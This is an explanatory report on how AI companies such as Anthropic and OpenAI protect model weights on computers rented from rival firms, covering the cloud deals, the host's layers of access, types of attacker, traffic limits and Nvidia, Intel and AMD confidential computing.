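# Protecting AI model weights on computers owned by a competitor

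## Which AI companies run their models on a rival's computers?

Most companies that build leading AI models rent some of the computers those models run on, and several of the largest providers build competing models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rents from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google, which makes the Gemini models, rents from SpaceX. In each case, the company renting the computers has to put its model's weights on machines that a competitor controls, and the weights are the part of its business that a competitor would most like to have.

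### Weights, training and serving

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. It calculates these probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and their values hold everything the model has learned. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive. Anyone who has that file and suitable software can run the model.

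Training finds the values of the weights. The software feeds text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, slightly adjusts every weight to reduce that error, and repeats this a vast number of times. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, with the chips exchanging results throughout. Some machines will fail in that time, so the company regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and whatever else it needs to resume training. Common training methods keep two running averages for every weight, so a full checkpoint is several times the size of the finished model.

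Serving a model, also called inference, means running it for users, with weights that no longer change. The company loads a copy onto a group of chips and, as demand grows, loads more copies onto more groups, often at several sites. A tenant that only serves its model from a host's machines still puts the complete, finished weights there, so they could be stolen even if the model was trained elsewhere. Training on the host's machines also exposes the checkpoints, the training code and some of the training data, which together reveal a good deal about how the company made the model.

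The tenant's software usually runs on top of the host's hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which looks to its tenant like a separate computer. The hypervisor decides which memory and how much processor time each virtual machine gets, and in an ordinary cloud it has more control over the machine than anything the tenant installs.

A tenant can encrypt model weights at rest (stored on a disk) and in transit (crossing a network). Both are routine, and both protect the weights from the host as long as only the tenant has the key. Protecting weights in use is harder. A chip cannot ordinarily compute with encrypted numbers, so the machine decrypts the weights first, which leaves them readable in memory on a conventional server. Confidential computing, a family of hardware protections, is the industry's attempt to protect them during this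 stage.

### Why rent from a competitor?

AI companies need years to obtain chips, buildings and electricity, and demand for AI has grown faster than they planned. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference in May 2026 that the company had prepared for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Because it was short of computing capacity, Anthropic limited how much customers could use Claude.

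Few firms have computing capacity on this scale, and most of them built it at least partly for their own models. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are competitors as well as suppliers, and might put their own needs first. A company files this document with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic also warned that the three companies might "gain insight" into its operations and computing needs, a phrase quoted in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). In the passages Forlini reports, Anthropic does not raise the possibility of a supplier copying its weights.

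*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic took $5.0 billion of computing capacity under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and that by the company's own account this cost significantly more than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts. Anthropic has started leasing dedicated data centers through partners, under the name Anthropic Direct, and expects these to make up a growing share of its computing investment.

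SpaceX's reasons for renting computers to a competitor are less obvious, and accounts of them differ. SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab and the maker of the Grok models, and now rents out xAI's huge Colossus clusters. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Axios that Colossus 1 had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into". *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, which points to engineering trouble: delays in linking the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away, aging network equipment and a mixture of chip generations. Both accounts could easily be true, because engineers could still use a site they cannot join to the main training cluster to answer Grok users' questions, if there were enough Grok users.

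### Anthropic's four hosts

Anthropic's contracts with the three big cloud companies are long and hard to leave. According to its October filing, it must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft through May 2033 and $110.0 billion with Amazon through April 2036 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The minimum for Google, through July 2033, was about $114.5 billion in that filing and $121.3 billion in the amended version (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, although it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft deal covering capacity that never arrives. All three companies are rivals that also own shares in Anthropic and buy its models.

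In May 2026 Anthropic announced a newer, looser arrangement with SpaceX, under which it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Axios reported at the time that xAI would continue its work at Colossus 2, a separate supercomputer, which suggested that xAI and Anthropic would at least work in different buildings.

SpaceX published its S-1 on 20 May. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, it disclosed that Anthropic's agreements covered both Colossus clusters and that it was training Grok 5, its next model, at Colossus 2. Tom Brown of Anthropic wrote the same day that Anthropic would add capacity in Colossus 2 throughout June, in a post that appears in HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Anthropic was therefore moving into the site where SpaceX was training a direct competitor to Claude.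 The passage from the filing does not describe how SpaceX keeps Anthropic's work separate from its own.

The price in that filing was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its headline. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request". SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June put the capacity at about 325,000 chips and added that neither party could give notice in the first three months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and traces how the terms changed. SpaceX also told the regulator that if Anthropic left, it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models, so machines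 now running Claude might later run Grok.

By October the two companies had enlarged the deal considerably. According to its S-1, Anthropic will spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. Either company can still leave with 90 days' notice, but it can't give notice until an initial period ends, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Anthropic will owe much less than $120.5 billion if either company leaves early.

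SpaceX now depends on income from renting computing power to rivals. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one unnamed customer supplied 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. By late November, Udinmwen (2026) had reported in *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* that SpaceX made more than half its money from rentals to Anthropic and Google. Musk expects the business to grow and said in IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) that Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts.

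Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This total is a poor guide to how much of Anthropic's work will run on competitors' computers, because part of it goes to companies that build no rival model. In the version filed eight days earlier, about $213.8 billion of the total was also conditional or could be cancelled.

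### Google, Meta and OpenAI

Google is both a host and a tenant. It hosts Anthropic, and on 5 June 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Google would rent computing capacity from it for $920 million a month. The agreement runs from October 2026 through June 2029 and covers roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). Either party can leave on 90 days' notice after the end of 2026. Another term, which bears directly on the weights, is that Google keeps ownership of its AI models and related data, according to filing text reposted by a forum user, SmokingJoe (2026), in *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million*. Musk has since claimed that Google wants more capacity, according to Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026).

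Meta may become another host. The New York Times reported on 17 July 2026 that Anthropic was in very preliminary talks to lease about $10 billion of computing power from Meta, and CNBC confirmed the discussions (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute*). Meta trains its own models and has been preparing to enter the cloud business.

OpenAI rented computers only from Microsoft for years, then began using other suppliers as well. In the summer of 2025 it added Google's cloud to the suppliers behind ChatGPT. That October it committed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and a week later it announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. All three companies develop models that compete with OpenAI's.

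### Which of these deals involve training?

Companies seldom spell out what they do on which machines, so the evidence is uneven.

| Tenant and host | Use shown in public | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Amazon | Both | Anthropic named Amazon its primary cloud and training partner in November 2024; Amazon's cloud also offers Claude to customers |
| Anthropic on Google | Both | Google's October 2025 announcement cites Anthropic's experience of training and serving on Google chips |
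| Anthropic on Microsoft | Unclear | The November 2025 announcement is about scaling Claude on Azure, with no mention of training |
| Anthropic on SpaceX | Serving | Anthropic tied the capacity to higher usage limits |
| Google on SpaceX | Unclear, perhaps serving | A Google Cloud spokesperson cited the need to meet demand |
| Anthropic on Meta | None | Only preliminary talks have come to light |
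| OpenAI on Microsoft | Both | OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Azure and has served ChatGPT from it |
| OpenAI on Amazon | Both | The 2025 announcement covers ChatGPT and the training of new models |
| OpenAI on Google | Serving | OpenAI listed Google as a supplier for ChatGPT |

Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 capacity from its SpaceX deal together with higher limits for developers and for Claude Code, its programming tool. TechInformed reported that the company would use it to improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. This is good evidence that Anthropic uses Colossus 1 to serve its models to customers, but not that it trains them there. Brown's post about Colossus 2 does not specify the purpose. Anthropic may well train there, given the size of the contract and the newer chips, but neither company has published anything that establishes this.

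### What would a stolen copy be worth?

A host that copied the weights of a tenant's best model would have the product of a very expensive training run without paying for the run. It could use the model without the maker's usage limits or monitoring, and it could train the model further, including to remove its safety behavior. It could also generate answers in bulk to train a model of its own. A paying customer can also try to train a model on the answers, but the maker can notice and cut the customer off, and the customer never sees the model's internal workings.

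Most thieves would then need computers to run the stolen model on. A host already has them, including the kind of chip that the tenant's software runs on.

The copy would be much less useful for building the next model. Weights are the result of training and contain no usable account of the data, the methods the engineers tried and abandoned, or the code used to run the training. A thief who also took the checkpoints and training code would get closer. The copy would also lose much of its commercial value within months, because it would not improve after the theft while the original maker kept releasing better models.

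A rival that copied Claude would not gain Anthropic's customers either. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 by selling access to Claude, but a rival could hardly sell the same model under another name, because users would notice the resemblance and Anthropic would sue. The rival would do better to use the copy internally to write its code, speed up its research and train its own models, where nobody outside the company would see it.

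## What could the owner of the computers see or copy?

The owner of an ordinary machine can read almost anything a tenant puts on it, including model weights while they are in use. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are not yet practical for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models securely on another company's machines.

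No single employee of the host normally has all of this access. A technician who replaces a faulty drive can touch the machine but has no administrator password, and the administrator who has it may work in another country. What an employee could copy depends on which layer of the system they work on and who is helping them.

### Layers of access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two guides that divide a large computing site into zones for computing, storage, management and outside access. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) covers supercomputers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST released for comment in July, adapts the scheme to AI data centers.

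Technicians, guards and outside contractors can reach the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building and its staff out of their analysis, but they report that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, so people often have good reason to open machines. Anyone working on a machine can reach its drives, memory and internal connections. Encrypting the drives leaves the memory exposed. RAND, a research organization that studied how attackers might steal model weights, lists direct access to machines under "unauthorized physical access" (RAND 2024). The host's technicians are authorized, so locks and badges protect a tenant much less than they protect a company that runs its own building.

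Firmware is the built-in software that starts a machine and runs its components. Most servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main circuit board that the host's hardware and operations teams use to monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely. The controller has its own network, which a tenant normally can't reach. Guo and Tomlinson explain that it works independently of the operating system and can install firmware and change how the machine starts. Whoever runs the controller can therefore affect the machine before the tenant's security software starts. Malicious firmware can also survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

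A fairly small group of engineers is normally responsible for the hypervisor. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), an overview of how companies run language models on rented computers, warns that the hypervisor and administrators with full privileges can inspect a machine's raw memory and extract model weights from it. Software inside the tenant's virtual machine cannot reliably detect this. Some tenants instead rent whole physical machines, known as bare metal, which may have no host hypervisor, but the host still controls the firmware, the network and the building.

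A host that forbids its employees to log in to a tenant's machines still keeps the control plane. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as the administrative interfaces that let someone shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a tenant's services, including their security policies. The host can restrict who uses these interfaces, but it can't run a cloud without them.

Network engineers look after the switches and cables that connect the machines. Inside a cluster, chips exchange pieces of the model and of its training updates at very high speed, often directly from one machine's memory to another's. Guo and colleagues warn that these direct transfers can bypass the operating system's protections. Encrypting them takes time and effort, and on an ordinary cluster they may well be readable to anyone with access to the equipment in between. Traffic between the cluster and the outside world is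 usually encrypted, but the host can still see how much there is, when it flows and where it goes. A training run that spans several sites also uses long-distance links, and Guo and Tomlinson note that outsiders could try to intercept traffic there too.

Storage administrators manage the systems that hold checkpoints, training data and finished models. In the supercomputers that Guo and colleagues describe, nobody can effectively separate the right to administer storage from the right to administer the computers it serves, and a rogue machine that attaches itself to a shared file system has complete control of everything in it. Encrypting the stored files helps as long as the host can't get the key. Cloud companies offer to manage customers' keys, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a provider "essentially has access" to a key service it runs, both physically and over the network.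 A tenant can keep its keys elsewhere, but it still has to send one to the rented machine every time it loads the model, and on an ordinary machine the host can read the key when it arrives.

Finally, a job scheduler assigns work to machines and records what ran, on how many machines and for how long. The host's platform administrators run it unless the tenant brings its own. A scheduler needs extensive privileges to act on behalf of users, which makes it dangerous if misused. Guo and colleagues add that, depending on how a site has set up its systems, someone with full control of one computing machine may have full control of all of them. Well-run sites let only privileged administrators into the management zone, through an extra login step, and let even fewer of them into the systems that configure every other machine.

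Hosts legitimately need much of this access to repair machines and to protect the site from tenants who might be malicious. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that data centers monitor how tenants use the machines, data and models, in order to catch attacks. A host that is also a competitor learns a good deal about the tenant's work from the same monitoring.

A tenant can't easily find out how a host uses its access. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, notes that a developer using a third party's cloud doesn't know or control who can access the infrastructure and the data on it. The big cloud companies restrict their own staff's access, some tightly, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify these restrictions.

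### Training compared with serving

Training exposes more of the tenant's business than serving does. A training pipeline handles checkpoints, code and data, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also lists new model designs and alignment techniques (methods for shaping a model's behavior). Weights copied halfway through training would still be worth having, since a thief with enough chips could continue the training. The code and logs show what the engineers tried and which changes helped.

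All of this is spread over many linked machines, and the links need protection as much as the machines do. The chips must constantly combine their results, so the tenant can't confine the sensitive work to a few well-guarded servers.

Serving exposes fewer kinds of information, but in more places and for longer. Every copy of the finished weights stays in the chips' memory for as long as the company keeps it in service. Each site has its own technicians and contractors, and the company may use several hosts. Users' questions and the model's answers also pass through these machines.

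The serving software is also valuable because it must include the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, which a thief needs to run the model. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is much smaller and many more employees need to know it. Gekker and colleagues add that when an AI company and a cloud provider offer a model together, the provider can gain practical knowledge about running large models.

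One advantage for the defender is that training usually happens on a few closely managed clusters (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026, *CloakLM*). On rented computers, however, the host does some of that management.

A host can also learn about a tenant's work without reading any of its data. Management controllers report each machine's temperature and power use, and the host knows how many chips the tenant has and when they are busy. Training tends to load the chips steadily for weeks, while the load from serving tends to rise and fall with demand. A competitor could therefore make a fair guess at when a large training run began and ended, but it would learn much less about how good the resulting model was. This may be part of what Anthropic had in mind when it warned investors about its suppliers.

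The amount of data also differs. The largest models have a few trillion parameters (here, another word for weights), according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. If a model has a trillion parameters and stores each in two bytes, a common format, the finished weights take up 2 terabytes.

During training, the software keeps several numbers for each parameter. Besides the weight it calculates with, it stores the gradient, which shows how a change in that weight would affect the model's error. It also keeps a more precise copy of the weight, because many of the adjustments are too small to register in two bytes, and two running averages of recent gradients. In a common set-up, this comes to 16 bytes per parameter:

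| What the software keeps | Bytes per parameter | Total for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for calculation | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| Gradients | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Two running averages | 8 | 8 terabytes |
| Total | 16 | 16 terabytes |

A checkpoint can be somewhat smaller than 16 terabytes, because the software recalculates the gradients at every step and doesn't need to save them. Companies also use more compact formats, especially for serving, so a real model with a trillion parameters might take up half as much space or less.

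An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI data centers still use, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The finished weights in this example would fill 25 H100s, and the full set of training numbers would fill 200. Running or training the model takes more chips in practice, because they must also hold intermediate results.

### Four kinds of attacker

A curious technician could see or copy the least, because they can touch only a limited number of machines and usually can't log in to any of them. A large model can occupy dozens of chips, so one machine may hold only part of it. Cameras, escorts and records of every drive make theft harder. If the tenant has encrypted its drives and kept the key away from the host, a technician who steals one can't read the data on it.

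An administrator with broad rights is a much more serious threat, because administrators can reach thousands of machines remotely. The privileges used to fix a fault may also be enough to read a tenant's files or memory. The usual safeguards are to log everything administrators do, have different people review the logs, and require a second person's approval for anything sensitive. Anthropic, for example, requires two people to authorize access to its own model weights. These measures can work well, and the host also has reason to want them, since a dishonest administrator could steal from the host too. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, although AI companies disagree about whether a host's staff count as insiders.

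A team acting on an executive's orders would face far fewer obstacles. It could include people from every layer, the managers who approve requests for access, and the staff who review the logs. Requiring a second person's approval doesn't help if both people have the same instructions. On an unprotected machine, the tenant has no reliable technical way to stop such a team and might never find out what it had done. The main risk for the executive is that several people would have to keep the secret, and any of them could tell the tenant, a journalist or the police. The company could lose its cloud business if that happened.

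An outsider who breaks into the host starts with the access provided by the first stolen password or faulty program, and can eventually gain the same powers as an administrator. Unlike the executive's team, the outsider has to hide from the host's security staff as well as the tenant's, and get the data out of the host's network. In this case the host also wants to stop the attacker, and a large cloud company may well have better security staff than the tenant. But it is a more attractive target, because a single break-in could expose the models of several AI companies.

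Confidential computing is meant to deal with the worst of these cases. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker may completely control every machine, network and storage system outside the protected environment, and they treat the cloud provider as a possible attacker. Many of AI companies' everyday security measures depend on the network's owner trying to keep thieves out.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

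One such measure relies on the size of the weights. A system that serves a language model mostly sends out text, and a 1,000-word answer is only about 6 kilobytes. Two terabytes of weights are as much data as more than 300 million such answers. If the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, a thief has to send the weights out slowly or cause a surge in traffic that sets off an alarm.

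Anthropic introduced an early version of these limits in May 2025, as one of more than 100 security controls. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company said it expected to tighten them until stealing the weights without detection would be very difficult, even for someone who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It also said that working on the limits had forced it to understand how data left those systems, which made it better at detecting and responding to attacks.

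A limit on outgoing traffic depends on the defender controlling the outgoing connection, but on rented computers the host controls it. A tenant can set a limit in its own software or in the cloud's network settings, but the traffic still passes through the host's switches and lines, which the host's administrators can reconfigure. Much of the information that would alert the tenant to unusual traffic also comes from the host's equipment. The tenant's limit doesn't cover the host's own connections to the machines, including the management network.

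A limit on data leaving the site may not stop a rival host from using copied weights, because the host may have suitable machines in the same building. SpaceX, for example, rents out capacity at Colossus 2 and also trains its own model there.

Limits on outgoing traffic are still worthwhile for a tenant because they make theft harder for a dishonest employee of the tenant and for an outsider who has broken into the tenant's own systems. An outsider who has broken into the host and has an administrator's powers may be able to get around the tenant's limit, but would still have to get past the host's. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security data centers can limit the rate of traffic at their incoming and outgoing gateways. The host's limit protects every tenant from outsiders, but not from the host itself.

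Limits of this kind do little to protect a company's methods, whoever the attacker is. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that an algorithmic secret can be just a couple of lines of code, which makes it much harder to secure than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes such knowledge as scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. Someone can reveal part of it in a short conversation or by leaving it visible on a screen. A company that trains on a rival's computers puts some of this knowledge there along with the weights, and copying out a few pages of code would not show up as unusual traffic.

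## How does confidential computing keep the owner out?

Confidential computing runs the tenant's software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the host's own software can't read. The hardware encrypts data that leaves the TEE and blocks outside access to it, even by an administrator who controls the hypervisor, though the host can still turn the machine off.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the designers of confidential computing assume an attacker who may control the boot firmware, the operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices, and who may also have physical access. A rival that owns the machine is in this position. If the technology works, the tenant no longer has to trust the host but does have to trust the companies that made the chips.

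### Protected virtual machines

Server processors from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine, so the tenant can run an ordinary operating system and much the same software as before. Intel's technology is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor creates a temporary encryption key for it. All traffic to and from the memory chips passes through the processor's memory controller, which uses this key to encrypt data the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypt it when the virtual machine reads it. The key stays inside the processor, hidden from both the host and the tenant. A technician who removes the memory chips gets only encrypted data.

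The data is unencrypted inside the processor, so the design also has to stop the hypervisor from reading it through the processor. Even without the key, a hypervisor with its ordinary control over memory could do damage by swapping two encrypted pages (usually 4-kilobyte blocks) or restoring an old version of one.

AMD's processors keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and they stop the hypervisor from writing to pages that belong to a protected virtual machine. If the hypervisor reassigns a page, the virtual machine can't use it again until its own software accepts the change. Intel places a small program called the TDX module, which Intel writes and signs, between the hypervisor and the protected virtual machines. The module runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor can't enter, and the hypervisor has to go through the module to add or remove private memory.

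The hypervisor still controls when each virtual machine runs. When it interrupts one, some of the tenant's data is in the processor's registers, which hold the numbers for the calculation in progress. Both designs save the registers in protected memory before the hypervisor takes over. The hypervisor can still track how long each virtual machine runs and how much memory it has, and can slow or stop the virtual machine. Neither company tries to prevent this, because a host needs to manage its own machines.

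### What the tenant still has to trust

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold. On an ordinary rented machine, it includes the host's hypervisor, operating system and boot firmware. Confidential computing removes those, leaving the processor and its microcode, together with the TDX module on Intel's chips or the firmware of a small security processor on AMD's. Researchers have found flaws in both designs, which Intel and AMD had to fix with updates.

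The software inside the virtual machine, including a complete operating system, is also part of the trusted computing base. If a flaw in that software lets an intruder log in, confidential computing doesn't help the tenant. The virtual machine holds the tenant's code and data before they go to the GPU, and it has full control over the GPU's configuration. As Gu and colleagues point out, anyone who breaks into the virtual machine has therefore defeated the GPU's protection too.

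Using a GPU adds that chip, its firmware and its driver to the list. The GPU runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, so the host's hardware team can't install a version it has altered to copy out weights. The driver runs inside the tenant's virtual machine. Nvidia has published the source code for parts of the driver, but much of the surrounding software is closed source.

The tenant also depends on the host to turn the protection on, because the host sets the GPU's mode from outside the virtual machine. Before sending anything secret, the tenant needs signed evidence from the hardware that the protection is active, which is the purpose of attestation.

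### From the disk to the GPU

Suppose a tenant encrypts 2 terabytes of weights with its own key, uploads them to the host's disks, and later wants to load them onto protected GPUs. Disks and network cards can't reach a protected virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine sets aside some shared memory, which the host can read. The storage system puts the encrypted data there, and the virtual machine copies it into private memory and decrypts it.

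At this stage the tenant holds the key and releases it to the virtual machine only after checking the machine. The host can see when the virtual machine reads the file and how much it reads. Encryption hides the file's contents but not its length, so the host can make a good estimate of the model's size.

Once the weights are in private memory, the processor's key protects them instead of the tenant's key. The host can see that the virtual machine is busy, but not what it is working on.

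The weights then cross PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a processor and a GPU. Engineers often attach analyzers to this connection to find faults, according to Nvidia's own account of its protections, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). A host could use the same equipment to record a tenant's data. This is a realistic danger on an unprotected machine. Gu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers reconstructed AI models from memory and PCIe traffic.

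To protect this traffic, the Nvidia driver in the virtual machine and a control processor in the GPU first agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard method that works even if other people can read the connection. Both sides then derive separate keys from the secret for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100. Of these, 32 belong to the eight copy engines, the hardware that moves large amounts of data. Each engine has one key per direction for applications and another per direction for system software.

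The driver encrypts a block of weights and puts it in a part of shared memory called a bounce buffer. A copy engine in the GPU fetches the block, decrypts it and stores it in the GPU's memory. Each block comes with a tag, a short code calculated from the key and the encrypted data. If anyone alters the block on the way, the tag no longer matches and the decryption fails. The driver and the GPU also count the blocks and use the count in the encryption, so a host can't record a block and send it again later.

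The session keys exist only in the virtual machine and the GPU. The host can read the bounce buffer, but the data there is encrypted. The host can still observe how much data passes through the buffer and when.

Nvidia intends to offer a faster method on Blackwell when the processor also supports it. The GPU would read the virtual machine's private memory directly, and hardware at both ends would encrypt the connection. Data would no longer have to be copied through bounce buffers in shared memory, so programmers would have fewer chances to leave it unprotected by mistake. The software has been slow to arrive. According to Gu and colleagues, version 590 of Nvidia's driver still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and Linux gained its first support for encrypted PCIe connections only in February 2026.

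### Inside the GPU's memory

The GPU decrypts the weights when they arrive, and Nvidia then relies on access control to protect them. The GPU reserves most of its memory as a protected region, and a firewall in the chip stops the host from reading that region over PCIe. The circuits that do the calculations can't write outside the protected region, and the copy engines encrypt any data they move out of it.

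The idea grew out of copy protection for films. Nvidia's GPUs already had a protected area for decoded video, and only the display hardware could send pictures out of it.

Other routes into the GPU must also be blocked. The baseboard management controller, which the host uses to maintain the machine, can normally update a GPU's firmware and read its performance data. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that in protected mode the controller gets only basic information about the card's health. The GPU also disables its debugging port and its performance counters, which record the chip's activity in enough detail to reveal something about the work it is doing.

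The host can still measure how much electricity the machine uses. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protected mode did not raise a GPU's energy use and sometimes lowered it slightly. A rival could therefore still get the same hints about training and serving from power readings.

When the tenant leaves, the host resets the GPU. The reset destroys the keys, and the firmware blocks access to the memory until it has erased the contents, so neither the next customer nor the host should find any of the tenant's data there.

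### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Nvidia released its first protected GPUs, the Hopper generation, for early testing in July 2023. Blackwell followed, and in January 2026 Nvidia announced Vera Rubin, which it sells as a complete rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs called the NVL72.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | Nvidia's Vera |
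| Processor to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to Nvidia |
| GPU memory | Access control only | Access control; no published sign of encryption | Not clear |
| GPU to GPU | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to Nvidia |
| Most GPUs protected together | 8 | 8 | 72 |

Published descriptions disagree about whether the GPU encrypts its memory. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, write that a protected B200 keeps the weights encrypted "in GPU memory". Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". Read alone, either phrase suggests that the GPU encrypts the weights in its memory as an Intel or AMD processor does.

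Nvidia leaves the memory of the H100, a Hopper GPU, unencrypted because the memory chips are in the same sealed package as the processor and Nvidia considers them safe from common tools for tapping connections. Gu and colleagues also describe code and data as unencrypted in the GPU's memory while it works. Nvidia's original Hopper paper, Nertney (2023), *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, already contained the sentence about keys for "GPU memories", so that sentence can't be evidence of memory encryption on later chips. It probably refers to the keys for data entering and leaving the GPU.

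The best evidence on Blackwell is in Nvidia's 2025 release notes. *NVIDIA Trusted Computing Solutions* states that one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, encrypts the data moving to and from its memory chips, which are outside the processor's package and so easier to reach. The entry for the B200, whose memory is inside the package, has no such statement. Asad and Grunseid list the PCIe traffic, the commands and the links between GPUs as encrypted on a B200, but not the memory, though they did not test the system's security. The B200 therefore almost certainly protects its memory with access control, as the H100 does.

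It is less clear whether Vera Rubin GPUs encrypt their memory. Nvidia advertises protection that "extends security across the full rack-scale platform", which could mean either encryption or access control. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes every bus (a connection between components) as encrypted in transit. That could include the connection between a GPU and its memory, but more naturally refers to the connections between chips. Until Nvidia says otherwise, a tenant should assume that the weights are readable in the memory of these GPUs too.

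Memory encryption would do little against a software attack, because the GPU would decrypt the data for any program that got past its access controls. It would help against someone who opened the GPU's package and probed the connections inside. Nvidia doesn't claim to stop such sophisticated physical attacks, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and very likely to destroy the chip.

### Moving data between GPUs

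In Nvidia's machines, the GPUs that share a large model exchange data over fast connections called NVLink and through switches that join them.

Nvidia's Hopper GPUs don't encrypt the data they send each other through switches. A tenant that needs several Hopper GPUs must use a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a machine and their four switches to one protected virtual machine. No other customer shares the switches, and encryption still covers the PCIe traffic. But Gu and colleagues warn that someone who could intercept data at the switches or along the connections between GPUs might read or change it. They report that Nvidia left this traffic unencrypted for speed.

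Nvidia had earlier implied that NVLink traffic was encrypted. Nertney's 2023 paper listed NVLink and PCIe among the connections an attacker might tap, and said that Nvidia encrypted all paths in and out of the GPU. The 2025 edition mentions only PCIe in that passage and states that Hopper's NVLink traffic is unencrypted. This is the most obvious gap in the protection of a large model on a rival's Hopper machines, because the rival has permanent access to the hardware.

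The session keys have a weakness too. Nvidia warns in its release notes that software can't replace them in Protected PCIe mode while the virtual machine is running. An attacker with full control of the host could therefore collect a lot of data encrypted with the same keys and try to break them, though this would be extremely hard. Nvidia advises restarting the virtual machine to create new keys, and a tenant who does so often makes the attack even harder.

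Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts data before it crosses NVLink, the connection between GPUs, and decrypts it on arrival. Someone who taps the connection can measure the traffic but should not be able to read it. Nvidia's 2025 white paper describes protecting up to eight of these GPUs together, but its release notes from the same month listed a temporary limit of one B200 per virtual machine. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid could run models across eight B200s with encrypted NVLink.

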